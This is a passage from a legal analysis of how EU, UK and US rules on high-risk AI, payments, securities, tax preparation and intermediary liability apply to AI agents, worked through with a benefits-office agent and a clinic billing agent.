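Paragraph 90 is worded more broadly. The Commission denies the filter there to a system that is part of a complex system influencing individual decisions, and also to one that is part of "complex interconnected systems", such as agentic AI. The wording on interconnected systems doesn't require a high-risk purpose or any influence on a decision. Taken literally, it means that any component with a listed use loses the filter once it is part of an agentic system. An agent that only renames and files visa documents could be high-risk, while ordinary AI software doing the same work would be exempt.

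This is probably a drafting error. Paragraph 90 cites paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, not agents, and presumably should cite paragraph 75. If so, the two paragraphs should have the same scope. The literal reading would also leave paragraph 76 with almost no role for agents. A stricter rule has some merit, because an agent's plan can change from case to case and a provider can't easily prove that a procedural component will stay procedural. But such a rule should depend on what the agent can do. The word "agentic" alone is a weak basis, since it covers both a filing assistant and a system that pays out benefits. The Commission could fix the problem in the final text by repeating the condition from paragraph 75.

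### General-purpose agents

Many agents are not made for a particular use. The same computer-use agent can fill in a spreadsheet and process job applications, even if its provider never mentioned job applications. Article 3(12) bases a system's intended purpose on the provider's own documents and marketing, so a provider could try to stay out of Annex III by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

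Under paragraph 12 of the draft, the European Commission will assume that a system's purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude those uses. This applies in particular where the uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. For instance, a provider that forbids recruitment in its terms has not effectively excluded it if a promotional video shows the agent ranking résumés.

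The approach is sensible, but its legal basis is not entirely secure. Under the Act, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of a system is by definition outside its intended purpose, so a provider could argue that paragraph 12 wrongly counts foreseeable uses as intended ones. The Commission would answer that the Act's definition of intended purpose includes marketing, so a company that advertises an agent for any office task has specified a purpose that includes the listed tasks. That answer is strong against such a company, but weaker against one that sells a very capable agent and says little about its uses.

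When a provider clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses, responsibility can pass to the customer. Under Article 25(1), an organization that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A benefits office that buys a general office agent and instructs it to assess claims could become the provider of a high-risk system. The office would then have to show that the agent meets requirements it was not designed for.

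The European Union's July 2026 amendments affect how much help the office would get. The original provider normally has to give the new provider technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. But it does not have to share any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers therefore have a strong reason to write such exclusions, and a customer that ignores one has the full duties but little of the information needed to meet them. However, paragraph 12 would keep the original provider responsible when its marketing contradicts the exclusion.

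### A benefits office's agent

Suppose a city's benefits office uses an agent for housing benefit applications. The agent sorts incoming applications, returns incomplete ones with a request for the missing information, and closes the file if the applicant has not replied within 30 days. A caseworker assesses every complete application. The agent never decides whether anyone is eligible, and its maker describes it as a filing assistant.

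The Commission has not ruled on this combination. The table shows how each action, and two close variations, would probably fare under the draft if the agent did nothing else.

| Action | Likely status on its own |
|---|---|
| Sorts applications by type of benefit | Exempt as a narrow procedural task, or not a listed use |
| Ranks applications by urgency | High-risk |
| Returns a form because a required field is empty | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
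| Returns a form because the evidence looks too weak | High-risk |
| Closes the file after the deadline | High-risk |

Sorting is exempt if the categories are fixed and don't reflect merit. The Commission places AI that only suggests which official should handle an application outside point 5(a). But ranking by urgency affects how soon people get help, and the Commission lists several such systems as high-risk.

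The Commission's draft counts an AI system as procedural if it detects and flags incomplete forms "to initiate their return to the applicant". The example comes from visa processing, but its reasoning isn't specific to visas. The draft does not specify whether an official or the software sends the form back. This should make little difference when a field is empty, because anyone can compare the form with the list of required fields and see whether the agent was right.

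Still, returning a form delays the application, and in some benefit schemes a later filing date could mean less money. The Commission classifies a similar system as high-risk partly because of delay. That system flags sickness benefit applications for possible irregularities, inaccuracies or fraud, and a caseworker then investigates them. Both systems delay the applications they flag, but deciding that a stated income looks wrong requires a judgment about the applicant's case, while finding an empty field does not. An agent that can read attachments will drift into making such judgments, for instance by returning an application because a landlord's letter does not seem to prove the rent. The filter has probably stopped applying by then, even if the agent has not yet closed any applications.

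If the agent only deals with empty fields, the filter covers its first two actions but not the third, closing the file, because that leaves the applicant with no benefit from that application. The Commission includes systems that only grant or deny benefits, even if they take no part in evaluating eligibility, so the provider could not easily object that the agent only compares two dates and evaluates nobody. The word "deny" is not in Annex III. The Commission adds it based on recital 58 and a "holistic approach" to the text. A provider might contest that addition in court, but the case would be hard to win, since an agent that ends an application has determined its outcome, and the filter does not cover systems that materially influence the outcome.

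The deadline applies only to files that the agent has marked as incomplete. The maker's better argument is that the agent decides nothing because the office's rules set the deadline, but this would be convincing only if the deadline applied to every file. If the agent overlooks an attachment, sends a letter to an old address and then closes the file, a person entitled to the benefit loses it without any official looking at the application.

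Once the agent closes files, its earlier actions are no longer exempt either, because they belong to the same system and the finding that a form is incomplete determines whether the file is at risk of closure. Having a simple timer close the files would not solve this. The timer alone is not an AI system, but it would act on the agent's markings, so the agent's output would still decide which applications end. Having a caseworker approve a list of closures would not be enough if the caseworker merely confirms it. The more promising arrangement is for the agent to return forms and send reminders, while a caseworker opens each overdue file, checks what is missing and decides whether to close it. The agent's mark would then prompt a review of the file without deciding the outcome.

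### Self-assessment and penalties

The provider decides whether its system meets one of the conditions, and no authority has to agree before the system goes on sale. If the provider concludes that the filter applies, the duties for high-risk systems do not apply to it or to the organizations that use the system. Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment before launch and to register the system in a public EU database.

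The Commission expects the document to describe the system's intended purpose, explain why the system has a listed use, name the condition that applies and explain why the system does not profile anyone. An authority can ask for the document at any time. For an agent, a useful assessment would also need to list the tools it can call and the records it can change, which the Commission does not request in the draft. Without that list, a statement of purpose such as "assists with case administration" could describe either sorting files or closing them.

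National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, can examine a provider's classification, order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and demand corrections. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to circumvent the rules. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover. The words "to circumvent" suggest that a provider who makes an honest mistake would have to correct it but would not be fined for the misclassification itself. Because the meaning of "narrow procedural task" is uncertain, it will often be debatable whether a provider has made a mistake.

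Under the July 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for supervising most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both the model and the system. This would include an office agent sold by the developer of the underlying model. The AI Office can inspect premises, order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them, and impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to comply. The benefits office would remain under its national authority unless it had become a provider itself. Two offices with nearly identical agents could therefore depend on different regulators, the AI Office or a national authority, to catch a misclassification.

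### The dispute over registration

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to end registration for systems that use the filter, as part of a package to simplify the AI Act, but the requirement was kept. The Commission had argued that registration was a disproportionate burden on providers because these systems pose no significant risk. Under the proposal, providers would still have had to write the assessment and show it to an authority on request.

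EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, wanted to keep the duty because, without it, a company could exempt itself from the high-risk rules and nobody outside the company would know. This seems the stronger argument, because the Commission assumes that providers have correctly classified their systems as posing no significant risk, which is the point in dispute. An authority can't ask for the assessment of a system it has never heard of. The duty also adds little work compared with the others in the Act, since a provider that has already written the assessment has most of what the form requires.

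The European Union kept the registration obligation in the final regulation, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But it deleted the short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk, and the list of member states where the system is available, from the information that providers must enter. The entry still includes the system's name, its intended purpose and the condition that the provider relies on.

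An applicant whose file an agent has closed could therefore find out that the provider regards the agent as performing a narrow procedural task, but not why. The deleted summary would have been the most useful part for anyone who wanted to challenge the classification. Authorities can still get the full reasoning, so it is mainly journalists, advocacy groups and the people affected who lose information. The Commission also encourages organizations that buy AI systems to check the database, but the benefits office would learn less from it than under the original rules.

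The rules for Annex III systems, including the filter, apply from December 2, 2027. The EU postponed them from August 2026 partly because technical standards were late. Providers that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the matching requirements. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps updated. The exemption for older systems whose design stays much the same applies here too, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. If the benefits office starts using its agent in 2027 and the design stays much the same, the agent could go on closing files for almost three years before the high-risk requirements apply.

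## Financial regulation: viewing an account, moving money and filing a return

Debiting a patient's bank account is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but payments law regulates it directly. Financial regulators distinguished viewing an account from moving money before AI agents were common. EU law, for example, has lighter rules for services that show people their accounts than for services that start payments from them. An agent that moves money is therefore less likely to go unregulated than one that edits a medical chart. However, the rules mostly depend on who holds the money and whose login the software uses, not on whether a person checked the payment.

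### Three tiers in EU payments law

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, known as PSD2, sorts companies that operate between customers and their banks into three tiers:

| Tier | What the company does | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Technical service provider | Supports payments without ever possessing the money | No license |
| Account information service | Accesses a customer's payment accounts and presents the data in one place | Registration and insurance |
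| Payment initiation service | Starts a payment from an account at another provider, at the customer's request | Authorization, €50,000 in capital and insurance |

Technical services include storing data, checking identities, running networks and supplying card terminals. To qualify for this exclusion, a provider must never hold the money, but that isn't enough, because PSD2 expressly keeps the other two tiers, viewing accounts and initiating payments, out of it. Guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) confirms that UK law does the same. If an agent tells a customer's bank to send €200 to a plumber, its maker can't avoid regulation on the grounds that the money went straight from the customer's bank to the plumber's.

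Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, allows a technical provider to transmit payment data but treats it as initiating payments if it can access a payment account with the customer's personal credentials, according to PayTechLaw's *Technical Service Provider or Payment Initiation Service?*. This test suits agents well because it depends on what the provider can do, whereas device law and the AI Act depend much more on what the maker says its product is for. A company that stores a customer's bank password for its agent would have trouble passing BaFin's test even if it marketed the agent as a budgeting assistant.

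Account information services face lighter regulation because they only read account data. They may access only the accounts the customer has chosen, and may use the data only for the service the customer requested. They currently need only register, and under the planned reform one registration will let them operate across the EU, as Freshfields notes.

Payment initiation services may start a payment but may not hold the payer's money or change the amount, the payee or any other feature of the transaction. The ban on changes assumes that the customer has already settled those features, as when a checkout button sends €49.90 to a named shop. An agent told to "pay whatever we owe the plumber" is given no amount and has to work one out from invoices. The instruction is probably still a request by the customer, so the service would still be payment initiation, but the ban would protect the customer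 much less.

A company that holds money for others usually needs authorization for a further payment service, such as carrying out transfers. The EU's Court of Justice recently found an exception. Betaal Garant, a Dutch company, has clients pay a contractor's fee into the account of an affiliated foundation, which holds it as security before forwarding it to the contractor. The Dutch central bank considered this an unlicensed payment service. Linklaters' *ECJ restricts scope of PSD2* explains that the Court disagreed because the company acted as an intermediary under an agreement with both the client and the contractor, and with the client's consent. According to Skadden's *Payment Service or Ancillary Service?* (2026), the underlying principle applies to services that use licensed providers' payment services only in an ancillary way.

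The maker of a shopping agent might argue that payment is similarly ancillary to finding and ordering the goods. But a shopping agent rarely has an agreement with both the buyer and every shop. The ruling also concerned receiving and forwarding money, so it gives little support to a company that starts payments from accounts held elsewhere.

### The new EU regulation and strong authentication

A Payment Services Regulation and a third Payment Services Directive (PSD3) will replace PSD2. The Council of the EU adopted both texts on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to 0, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). A European Parliament committee backed the regulation on December 1, and the final vote is due on December 14 (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Member states will have 21 months after the directive enters into force to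 apply it, and most of the regulation will apply from the end of that period (Arthur Cox, *PSD3 and PSR Final Compromise Texts Published*). Agents will therefore probably operate under PSD2 until late 2028.

The April 2026 compromise text, published as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the three tiers. It defines payment initiation as a service "to place a payment order" from an account at another provider. A payment order is an instruction to a provider requesting a payment. An agent places an order if it submits a transfer form, but arguably not if it only fills in the form and leaves the customer to submit it.

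The middle tier becomes slightly wider because an account information service may also pass the data it has gathered to another company, with the customer's consent. The Council explains in the recitals that a licensed company must always gather the data, even if an unlicensed one then uses it for lending or accounting. An agent's developer could therefore buy account data from a licensed firm and analyze it without a license of its own. Customers must be told who receives the data and why, but the license covers only the collection, not what the agent does as a result.

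Some digital wallets count as technical services too. A "pass-through" wallet stores a token that stands in for a payment card, or triggers a transfer from a bank account, without holding money. Under the compromise text, it is neither a payment instrument nor a payment initiation service if its operator also has contracts with the customer's bank or card issuer in a closed system. This exemption suits a phone that its owner taps at a till. If an agent can use the same wallet, the developer may argue that the agent is part of a technical service. The argument is weaker where the agent chooses the shop, the goods and when to pay, but none of the three conditions concerns who makes those choices.

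The strongest check on agents is a separate set of rules on strong customer authentication. For most online payments, the customer's provider must verify at least two independent elements: something only the customer knows, something only the customer has, or something the customer is, such as a fingerprint. For remote payments, the authentication must also be linked to a specific amount and payee, so customers know what they are authorizing. An agent can prepare such a payment, but a person normally has to confirm it. Customers who hand over their passwords to avoid this interruption weaken the safeguard, because a password that an agent's operator stores is no longer something only the customer knows.

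One way to avoid the interruption would be to treat the purchase as a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), such as a gym's monthly charge to a member's card. These transactions need strong authentication when the customer sets up the mandate, but not for each later payment. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that this doesn't work for an ordinary shopping agent, because a customer who says "buy me this" has triggered the payment. The customer must also give the mandate to the merchant under an agreement between them, whereas someone using a shopping agent usually gives it to the agent. A standing mandate to the merchant would still qualify.

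This reading closely fits the Council's definition, which requires that the transaction not need "a specific action of the payer" to trigger it. But it has the awkward result that a customer who wants an agent to compare ten shops and buy from the cheapest has to confirm the payment, while a customer who has signed a mandate with a single shop does not. The mandate may be no safer if it allows large or variable amounts.

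A shopping agent's developer might also rely on the exclusion for commercial agents, which takes certain transactions out of the regulation. A commercial agent is a person or company authorized by agreement to negotiate or conclude purchases for only the buyer or only the seller, with "a real scope" to do so. A capable shopping agent fits this description well, and the more independent it is, the better it fits. But software can't be a party to the agreement, so the developer would have to be the commercial agent and accept that it is negotiating for each customer. The European Banking Authority must issue guidelines on this exclusion within a year of the regulation's entry into force. It should settle whether a company can meet the "real scope" condition entirely through software, because otherwise the most independent shopping agents would have the best case for avoiding payments law.

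Technical providers will still have some duties. They can be liable for direct losses, up to the amount of the transaction, if they fail to provide what strong authentication requires. The EU also plans to review whether some technical services should lose their exclusion. European regulators signaled in December 2026 that the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers the technology that financial firms depend on, could reach specialist AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). Extending the Act to these companies would address the danger of many banks relying on the same model, but not the question of whether an individual agent paid the right bill.

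### Money transmission in the United States

US federal law has no license for payment initiation. The nearest regime covers money transmitters, which accept money or a substitute for it from one person and send it to another person or place. They must register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, and run an anti-money-laundering program. Most states also license money transmitters.

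The federal definition of a money transmitter excludes a person that only provides "delivery, communication, or network access services" that a transmitter uses to support its business (FinCEN's *31 CFR 1010.100(ff) General Definitions*). A telephone company that carries a transmitter's messages is a clear example. An AI agent's developer may struggle to qualify, because an agent that decides whom to pay does more than deliver messages, and because the agent works for the customer, while the exclusion covers services that the transmitter uses.

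The developer of a payment agent usually doesn't need an exclusion from the money transmitter rules, because it isn't a money transmitter. If an agent tells a customer's bank to pay a bill, for example, the developer never accepts the money. In its guidance on cryptocurrency businesses, FinCEN (2019) distinguishes the person who initiates a transaction from the money transmitter that executes it. An agent that only sends the instruction is initiating the payment on the customer's behalf, however much freedom it has to choose the payee.

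The position changes if a customer loads $500 into the developer's account for the agent to spend, because the developer then accepts money and sends it on. FinCEN also treats companies that host customers' cryptocurrency wallets as money transmitters. A developer that holds customers' cryptocurrency and lets its agent send it would be in much the same position.

American law thus has no equivalent of the EU's third tier. This is reasonable for rules meant to catch money laundering, since it is hard to hide money through a company that never handles any. But it also means that a company needs no federal approval before its agent starts ordering payments from thousands of people's accounts. Banks and money transmitters still have their own duties when they execute those payments.

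### Access to account data under section 1033

An AI agent usually needs to see an account before making a payment from it. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires financial companies to give consumers their account data on request. The act defines a consumer as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". "Agent" here has its ordinary legal meaning of a person or company that acts for someone else.

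In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule to implement the section. The rule let an outside company obtain the data once the company had told the consumer what it would collect, promised to follow certain limits and received the consumer's express consent. The company could collect and use only what it reasonably needed for the service the consumer had requested, and consent lasted no more than a year. An AI company could qualify the same way as a budgeting app.

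The rule gave no one a right to make a bank carry out a payment, but the data it covered included the information needed to start one, such as an account number and routing number or a tokenized substitute. An agent with read-only permission could therefore obtain what it needed to set up a debit through another channel. In EU law, by contrast, a company that goes from viewing an account to starting payments moves into a different regulatory tier.

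Banks challenged the rule in court, and the CFPB reopened it in August 2025. Among other things, the bureau asked what "representative" means and whether it should be limited to those with fiduciary duties (duties to act loyally in another person's interest). It also asked about data security, privacy and whether banks may charge for access. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the bureau finished reconsidering it.

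The fiduciary reading has some support in the words around "representative", since trustees and legal agents both owe such duties. It would probably exclude many companies that merely use data with the consumer's permission. But a fiduciary duty might be a useful condition for AI agents. A company whose software can see all of a customer's spending and act on it resembles a legal agent more than a budgeting app does, and a duty of loyalty would stop it from steering the customer to a lender that pays it a commission, for example. However, smaller companies might withdraw, and consumers might go back to sharing passwords, which gives an agent broader access with fewer limits.

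### Who bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly

Suppose a woman in Ohio tells an agent to pay her $120 electricity bill, and it pays $1,200 to the wrong company. The U.S. rule Regulation E governs most electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts and limits consumers' losses from unauthorized ones. The limit can be as low as $50 if the consumer promptly reports a lost or stolen card. A transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit.

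The definition does not cover a transfer by someone to whom the consumer gave the "access device" (a card, code or other means of access to the account), unless the consumer has told the bank that this person is no longer authorized. Under the official commentary, the consumer is "fully liable" if that person, such as a relative or co-worker, exceeds the authority given. If the woman gave the agent her bank login, she would probably lose the whole $1,200 unless the recipient returned it.

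Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, so software can't be the "person other than the consumer". A bank could treat the agent as the woman's tool, which would mean that she initiated the transfer herself and bears the loss. It could instead treat the company running the agent as the person, but she would still bear the loss, because the exception applies when she has given that company access.

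Her position may be better if the agent connected through a token that the bank issued to the company. She would never have handed over a card or password, so the exception would apply less clearly, and the company would have had actual authority to pay $120 but not $1,200. Regulators have good reason to settle this point, because the safer technical method shouldn't leave consumers unsure whether they are protected. Protection is equally uncertain when prompt injection causes the payment. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorized when a thief obtained the access device through fraud, but someone who tricks an agent with hidden text may never obtain the device.

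The old exception was fair when it covered people lending their bank cards to relatives, because cardholders could judge whom to trust and banks could not. A consumer is much less able to judge whether an agent will misread an invoice. The company that built the agent can test it on thousands of invoices and set a spending limit, so it is usually better placed to bear the loss. Regulation E doesn't require the company to bear it unless the company counts as a financial institution or service provider under the regulation, for instance because it issued the consumer an access device. Otherwise the consumer has to rely on the company's terms of service or sue it.

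In the EU, PSD2 requires the bank to refund the customer for an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. If a payment initiation service was involved and is responsible, it must then compensate the bank. The service also has to prove that, within its part of the process, the payment was authenticated, correctly recorded and free of technical faults.

But this helps only if the payment was unauthorized. If the customer confirmed the $1,200 equivalent on a phone without reading it, the payment was probably authorized, even though the agent had prepared it wrongly. The Portugal Brief reports that the planned regulation would add refunds within 15 business days, subject to conditions, for people tricked by fraudsters posing as their bank. That would not cover an agent's own mistake, since no fraudster is involved. It is less clear what happens when a fraudster's fake bank message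 fools the agent and no human reads it.

All these rules require evidence of what the customer allowed, and banks often don't have it. Panelists at the November conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, discussed how a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper had authorized (PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026)). EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, is developing a framework that would let merchants, card issuers and networks see what a consumer authorized an agent to do (PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026)). A record showing "electricity bill, at most $150" would let a bank block the wrong payment before it left the account. If the instruction were vaguer, such as "take care of my bills", even a perfect record wouldn't settle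 a dispute over what the customer had allowed.

The UK has gone furthest toward rules written for agents. In October 2026 the FCA announced plans for a framework on "agentic finance", covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). These are the right subjects, because current law covers who holds the money but barely covers how a customer delegates a choice to software. The framework is still only a plan, and the UK's existing payment tiers and liability rules continue to apply.

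### Step 5 of the clinic agent

In step 5, the clinic agent collects the patient's share of the bill. Unlike a shopping agent, it works for the party receiving the money. Its legal status depends on how the money gets from the patient to the clinic, as the table shows. The table's classifications are inferences from the rules, not regulators' decisions.

| How the agent collects the money | Its maker's status in the EU | Its maker's federal status in the US |
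|---|---|---|
| It tells the practice's payment provider to debit the patient under an existing mandate | Probably a technical service provider | Not a money transmitter |
| It logs in to the patient's bank with the patient's credentials and sends a transfer | Payment initiation service | Not a money transmitter |
| It has the patient's money sent to its maker's account, and the maker pays the practice | Payment service, unless the Betaal Garant reasoning applies | Money transmitter, unless another exclusion applies |

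The arrangement in the first row is the most likely. The practice is the payee, its bank or card processor collects the money, and the agent only supplies the amount and the date, so no one has to place an order on the patient's behalf. The arrangement in the second row falls under BaFin's test. In the third, the maker's best hope in the United States is a separate exclusion for companies that process payments for goods or services. The processor must have an agreement with the seller and use a clearing system limited to regulated institutions. Many states have a similar exemption for companies that collect money as the seller's agent.

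Adding human approval at the practice changes none of these results. A maker in the first row is a technical provider whether a clerk checks each bill or the agent debits 400 patients overnight. The maker stays in the lightest tier even if the agent misreads the insurer's statement and takes €900 from a patient instead of €90.

Strong authentication would not necessarily stop the payment either. A patient who has agreed to pay the practice's bills by card can give it a mandate, and the practice can then charge the card without further action by the patient. The patient confirms the mandate once, perhaps a year before the agent decides to take €900. Berryman thinks this arrangement remains available for agents. It satisfies the Council's definition because the payer and the payee have a real agreement for services.

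The patient can still get the money back fairly easily in the EU. Under current law, a payer can reclaim a direct debit in euros within eight weeks without giving a reason. For a card payment initiated by the payee, the payer can claim a refund if the mandate did not state the exact amount and the charge was more than the payer could reasonably expect. The planned regulation keeps this difference, so direct debit is the better choice for a practice that wants to protect patients from its agent's mistakes.

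In the United States, a debit for the wrong amount can also count as an error under Regulation E, even if the patient authorized some payment. The bank must then investigate, normally within ten business days, and provisionally credit the account if it needs longer. The private rules of the US clearing network also let a consumer's bank return a debit that doesn't match the authorization, which sends the loss back toward the practice. Giving a clinic an account number for a bill is quite different from lending it a bank card, though a bank might argue that the patient gave the practice access and must accept what it did.

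Patients are better protected from mistakes by a clinic's AI agent than from mistakes by their own. If a patient's agent sends the clinic $900 instead of $90, Regulation E may treat the payment as the patient's own doing. If the clinic's agent makes the same mistake and takes $900, the patient can dispute the charge and the clinic has to justify it. Because the clinic will usually end up paying for its agent's mistakes, it has a reason to check the agent's work.

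### Passing on an order and arranging a deal

A similar problem arises in securities law when software helps people trade. In the UK, article 25 of the Regulated Activities Order covers two kinds of arranging. The first is making arrangements for another person to buy or sell a particular investment. The second is broader and covers arrangements made with a view to participants buying or selling investments, such as running a service that brings traders together. A company that does either as a business generally needs authorization from the FCA.

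Under article 27, a company does not fall within the broader kind of arranging "merely by providing means" for the parties to a transaction to communicate with each other. Internet providers and messaging apps are natural examples. This exclusion doesn't apply to the first kind of arranging, but article 26 excludes arrangements that would not bring about the transaction.

An agent that forwards a customer's exact order to a broker might count as a means of communication. But if the customer says "buy £2,000 of a cheap index fund" and the agent chooses the fund, opens the order form and submits it, the agent does far more than connect the parties. The purchase would not happen in that form without the agent, so article 26 is unlikely to exempt it either. The company operating the agent might also be dealing in investments on the customer's behalf, which is a separate regulated activity. The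 word "merely" excludes almost any agent that makes a choice of its own, as "only" does in the American money rules.

The United States recently made a similar distinction for cryptocurrency. Anyone in the business of "effecting transactions in securities for the account of others" is a broker and must generally register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). On April 13, 2026, SEC staff issued a statement on software used to prepare trades in crypto assets that count as securities. The staff will not object if a provider of this software operates without registering as a broker, as long as it meets certain conditions. Markets Media's *SEC Provides Safe Harbor for Digital Asset User Interfaces* (2026) reprints the statement.

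The SEC staff statement on broker-dealer registration covers websites, browser extensions and apps that help with "user-initiated" transactions from self-custodial wallets, in which users control their own cryptographic keys. The software converts details the user has identified, such as whether to buy or sell and how much, into code for a blockchain (Fintech and Digital Assets, *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces*, 2026). The statement doesn't address custodial wallets, whose operators control the keys.

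A language model could do this conversion and probably stay within the statement. For example, a user might type "sell 40 of these tokens", check the transaction that the model drafts, and sign it. An agent told to "sell when the market looks weak" fits much less well, because the user started the arrangement but did not initiate the particular sale, and the agent determined its timing and perhaps its size. If the agent can also sign with the user's key, the wallet is no longer really self-custodial. Being paid to choose customers' investments may also trigger investment adviser law.

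The SEC staff's statement gives developers a useful model for separating preparation from action, because the user's signature comes between the two. But it is a limited basis for anything broader. It gives the staff's views on one kind of asset, and the staff will treat it as withdrawn after five years unless the SEC acts, according to National Law Review's *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Covered User Interfaces* (2026).

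### Completing and filing a tax return

The exemption for clerical help in US tax law predates personal computers. Under section 7701(a)(36) of the Internal Revenue Code, a tax return preparer is a person who prepares all or a substantial portion of a return for compensation. But providing "typing, reproducing, or other mechanical assistance" does not by itself make someone a preparer. Preparers have to sign the returns, include an identification number and give taxpayers a copy. They can face penalties if they understate the tax by taking an unreasonable position.

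Suppose a freelance translator pays for an AI agent that completes and files her tax return using her bank statements and income forms. Copying $61,400 from an income form into the matching box is mechanical work. But the agent also determines how much tax she owes when it decides that a new laptop was a business expense, that her spare room qualifies as a home office and that a payment from her brother was a gift. Because it makes those decisions, the exemption no longer fits, and the company selling the agent is probably a return preparer.

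Tax software can count as more than mechanical help. In 1985 rulings on computerized return services, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) considered whether the program made substantive tax determinations. In practice, though, the IRS treats a return that someone completes with ordinary consumer software as self-prepared. That makes sense when the program asks whether the taxpayer used a room only for work and the taxpayer answers. If an AI agent infers the answer from photographs and electricity bills, the taxpayer no longer does the part that made the return self-prepared.

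The IRS has a more exact rule for companies that file returns electronically. A company that only collects finished returns and transmits them is not their preparer. It may fix transposed digits, misplaced entries, spelling mistakes and arithmetic, but it becomes the preparer if it makes a substantive change to correct an error. This is a better test for an agent than "mechanical" alone because a developer can write it into the software, so that the agent corrects a sum but asks the taxpayer before moving a laptop from personal to business spending.

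Submitting therefore matters much less in tax law than in EU payments law. An agent that submits finished returns without altering them is a transmitter, however many it submits, while one that works out a return is a preparer, even if the taxpayer files it. Under EU payments law, an agent can calculate a bill without a license but needs one to place the payment order. The tax rule is arguably better aimed, since the harm comes from errors such as a wrong deduction, not from submitting the return.

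The duties of tax return preparers are written for humans. Treasury regulations define the signing preparer as the individual with primary responsibility for the return's overall accuracy, and only individuals can get a preparer identification number. A company whose agent completes returns without staff review may have no one who fits that description. It could hire preparers to review and sign the returns, but a preparer who signs several hundred a day can't examine each deduction.

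The taxpayer must also sign the return under penalty of perjury. When a company files for her, she normally signs an authorization after seeing the completed return, much as a bank customer confirms the amount and payee of a transfer. If she instead gives the agent her electronic filing PIN in January and it files in March, she has not reviewed the figures she is swearing to. The IRS could then dispute whether she validly signed the return, and she would still owe any tax the agent left out.

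## Privacy and communications law: conduits, processors and automated decisions

A company that only transmits finished tax returns is not their preparer. Communications and privacy law have a similar idea, the conduit, which is a service that carries information for others without choosing, changing or using it. Conduits are usually compared to the postal service. A conduit is exempt from liability for what it carries, or from the duties of companies that handle personal data. The clinic agent seems to act as a conduit when it sends a record to a specialist in step 6, but it also prepares the contents and addresses them to the recipient.

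### The EU's mere-conduit test

The clearest legal definition of a passive service is in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online intermediaries. Article 4, reproduced in Prighter's *Liability of Providers of Intermediary Services*, protects a "mere conduit" from liability for information that it transmits over a communication network for a customer. The provider must meet three conditions:

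- It does not initiate the transmission.
- It does not select the receiver.
- It does not select or modify the information.

An internet provider that carries an email meets all three conditions, because the sender wrote the message, addressed it and pressed send. According to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Categories of intermediary services*, the provider may hold a copy only for the time reasonably necessary for the transmission. It may also make technical changes that leave the content intact, such as splitting the message into packets. Apart from this, the provider must be "in no way involved" with the information, under recital 21 in the Council of the EU's text of the Act.

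The clinic agent can fail all three conditions in a single step. It starts the transmission when it concludes that the specialist needs the record, finds the specialist in a directory, and picks which documents to attach. If it also writes a summary, the exemption is even less likely to apply, because the DSA protects only information supplied by the customer, not by the provider.

A physician could remove this discretion by attaching a file, naming the specialist and telling the agent to send it. The agent would then arguably meet the three conditions, but it might still not be a conduit, because Article 4 covers services that consist of transmitting information in a network or giving access to one. An agent uses the email network much as a secretary does, and its maker doesn't run that network.

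Failing the test doesn't make anyone liable. Under Recital 17, the exemptions establish only when a provider can't be held liable for illegal content, and other laws determine when it can. Sending a record to the right specialist is lawful whether or not the sender is a conduit. The test is more useful as a model for other exemptions, because its three conditions, unlike the verb "transfer", concern particular choices, and someone examining an agent's logs could find out who made each one.

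### From an active role to control by algorithm

The DSA has a separate exemption for hosting services, which store information for customers. A host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has added the condition that the host must be neutral.

The leading case, *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), concerned eBay listings that infringed L'Oréal's trademarks. The CJEU held that eBay could store sellers' offers, set the terms of its service, charge for it and give customers general information without losing the exemption. But if eBay helped sellers by promoting particular offers or optimizing how they looked, it played an "active role" that gave it knowledge of the data or control over them, and it could not claim the exemption for those offers. An agent that rewrites a seller's listing and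 decides when to advertise it provides almost exactly this kind of help.

Automated services could still argue that nobody at the company had looked at the content. The CJEU largely rejected this argument in June 2026, in a case about Coyote, a driving app that passes on drivers' reports of roadside police checks. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Information society services* (2026), a provider controls information if it uses an algorithm to determine under what conditions, how and in what order of priority to rebroadcast it.

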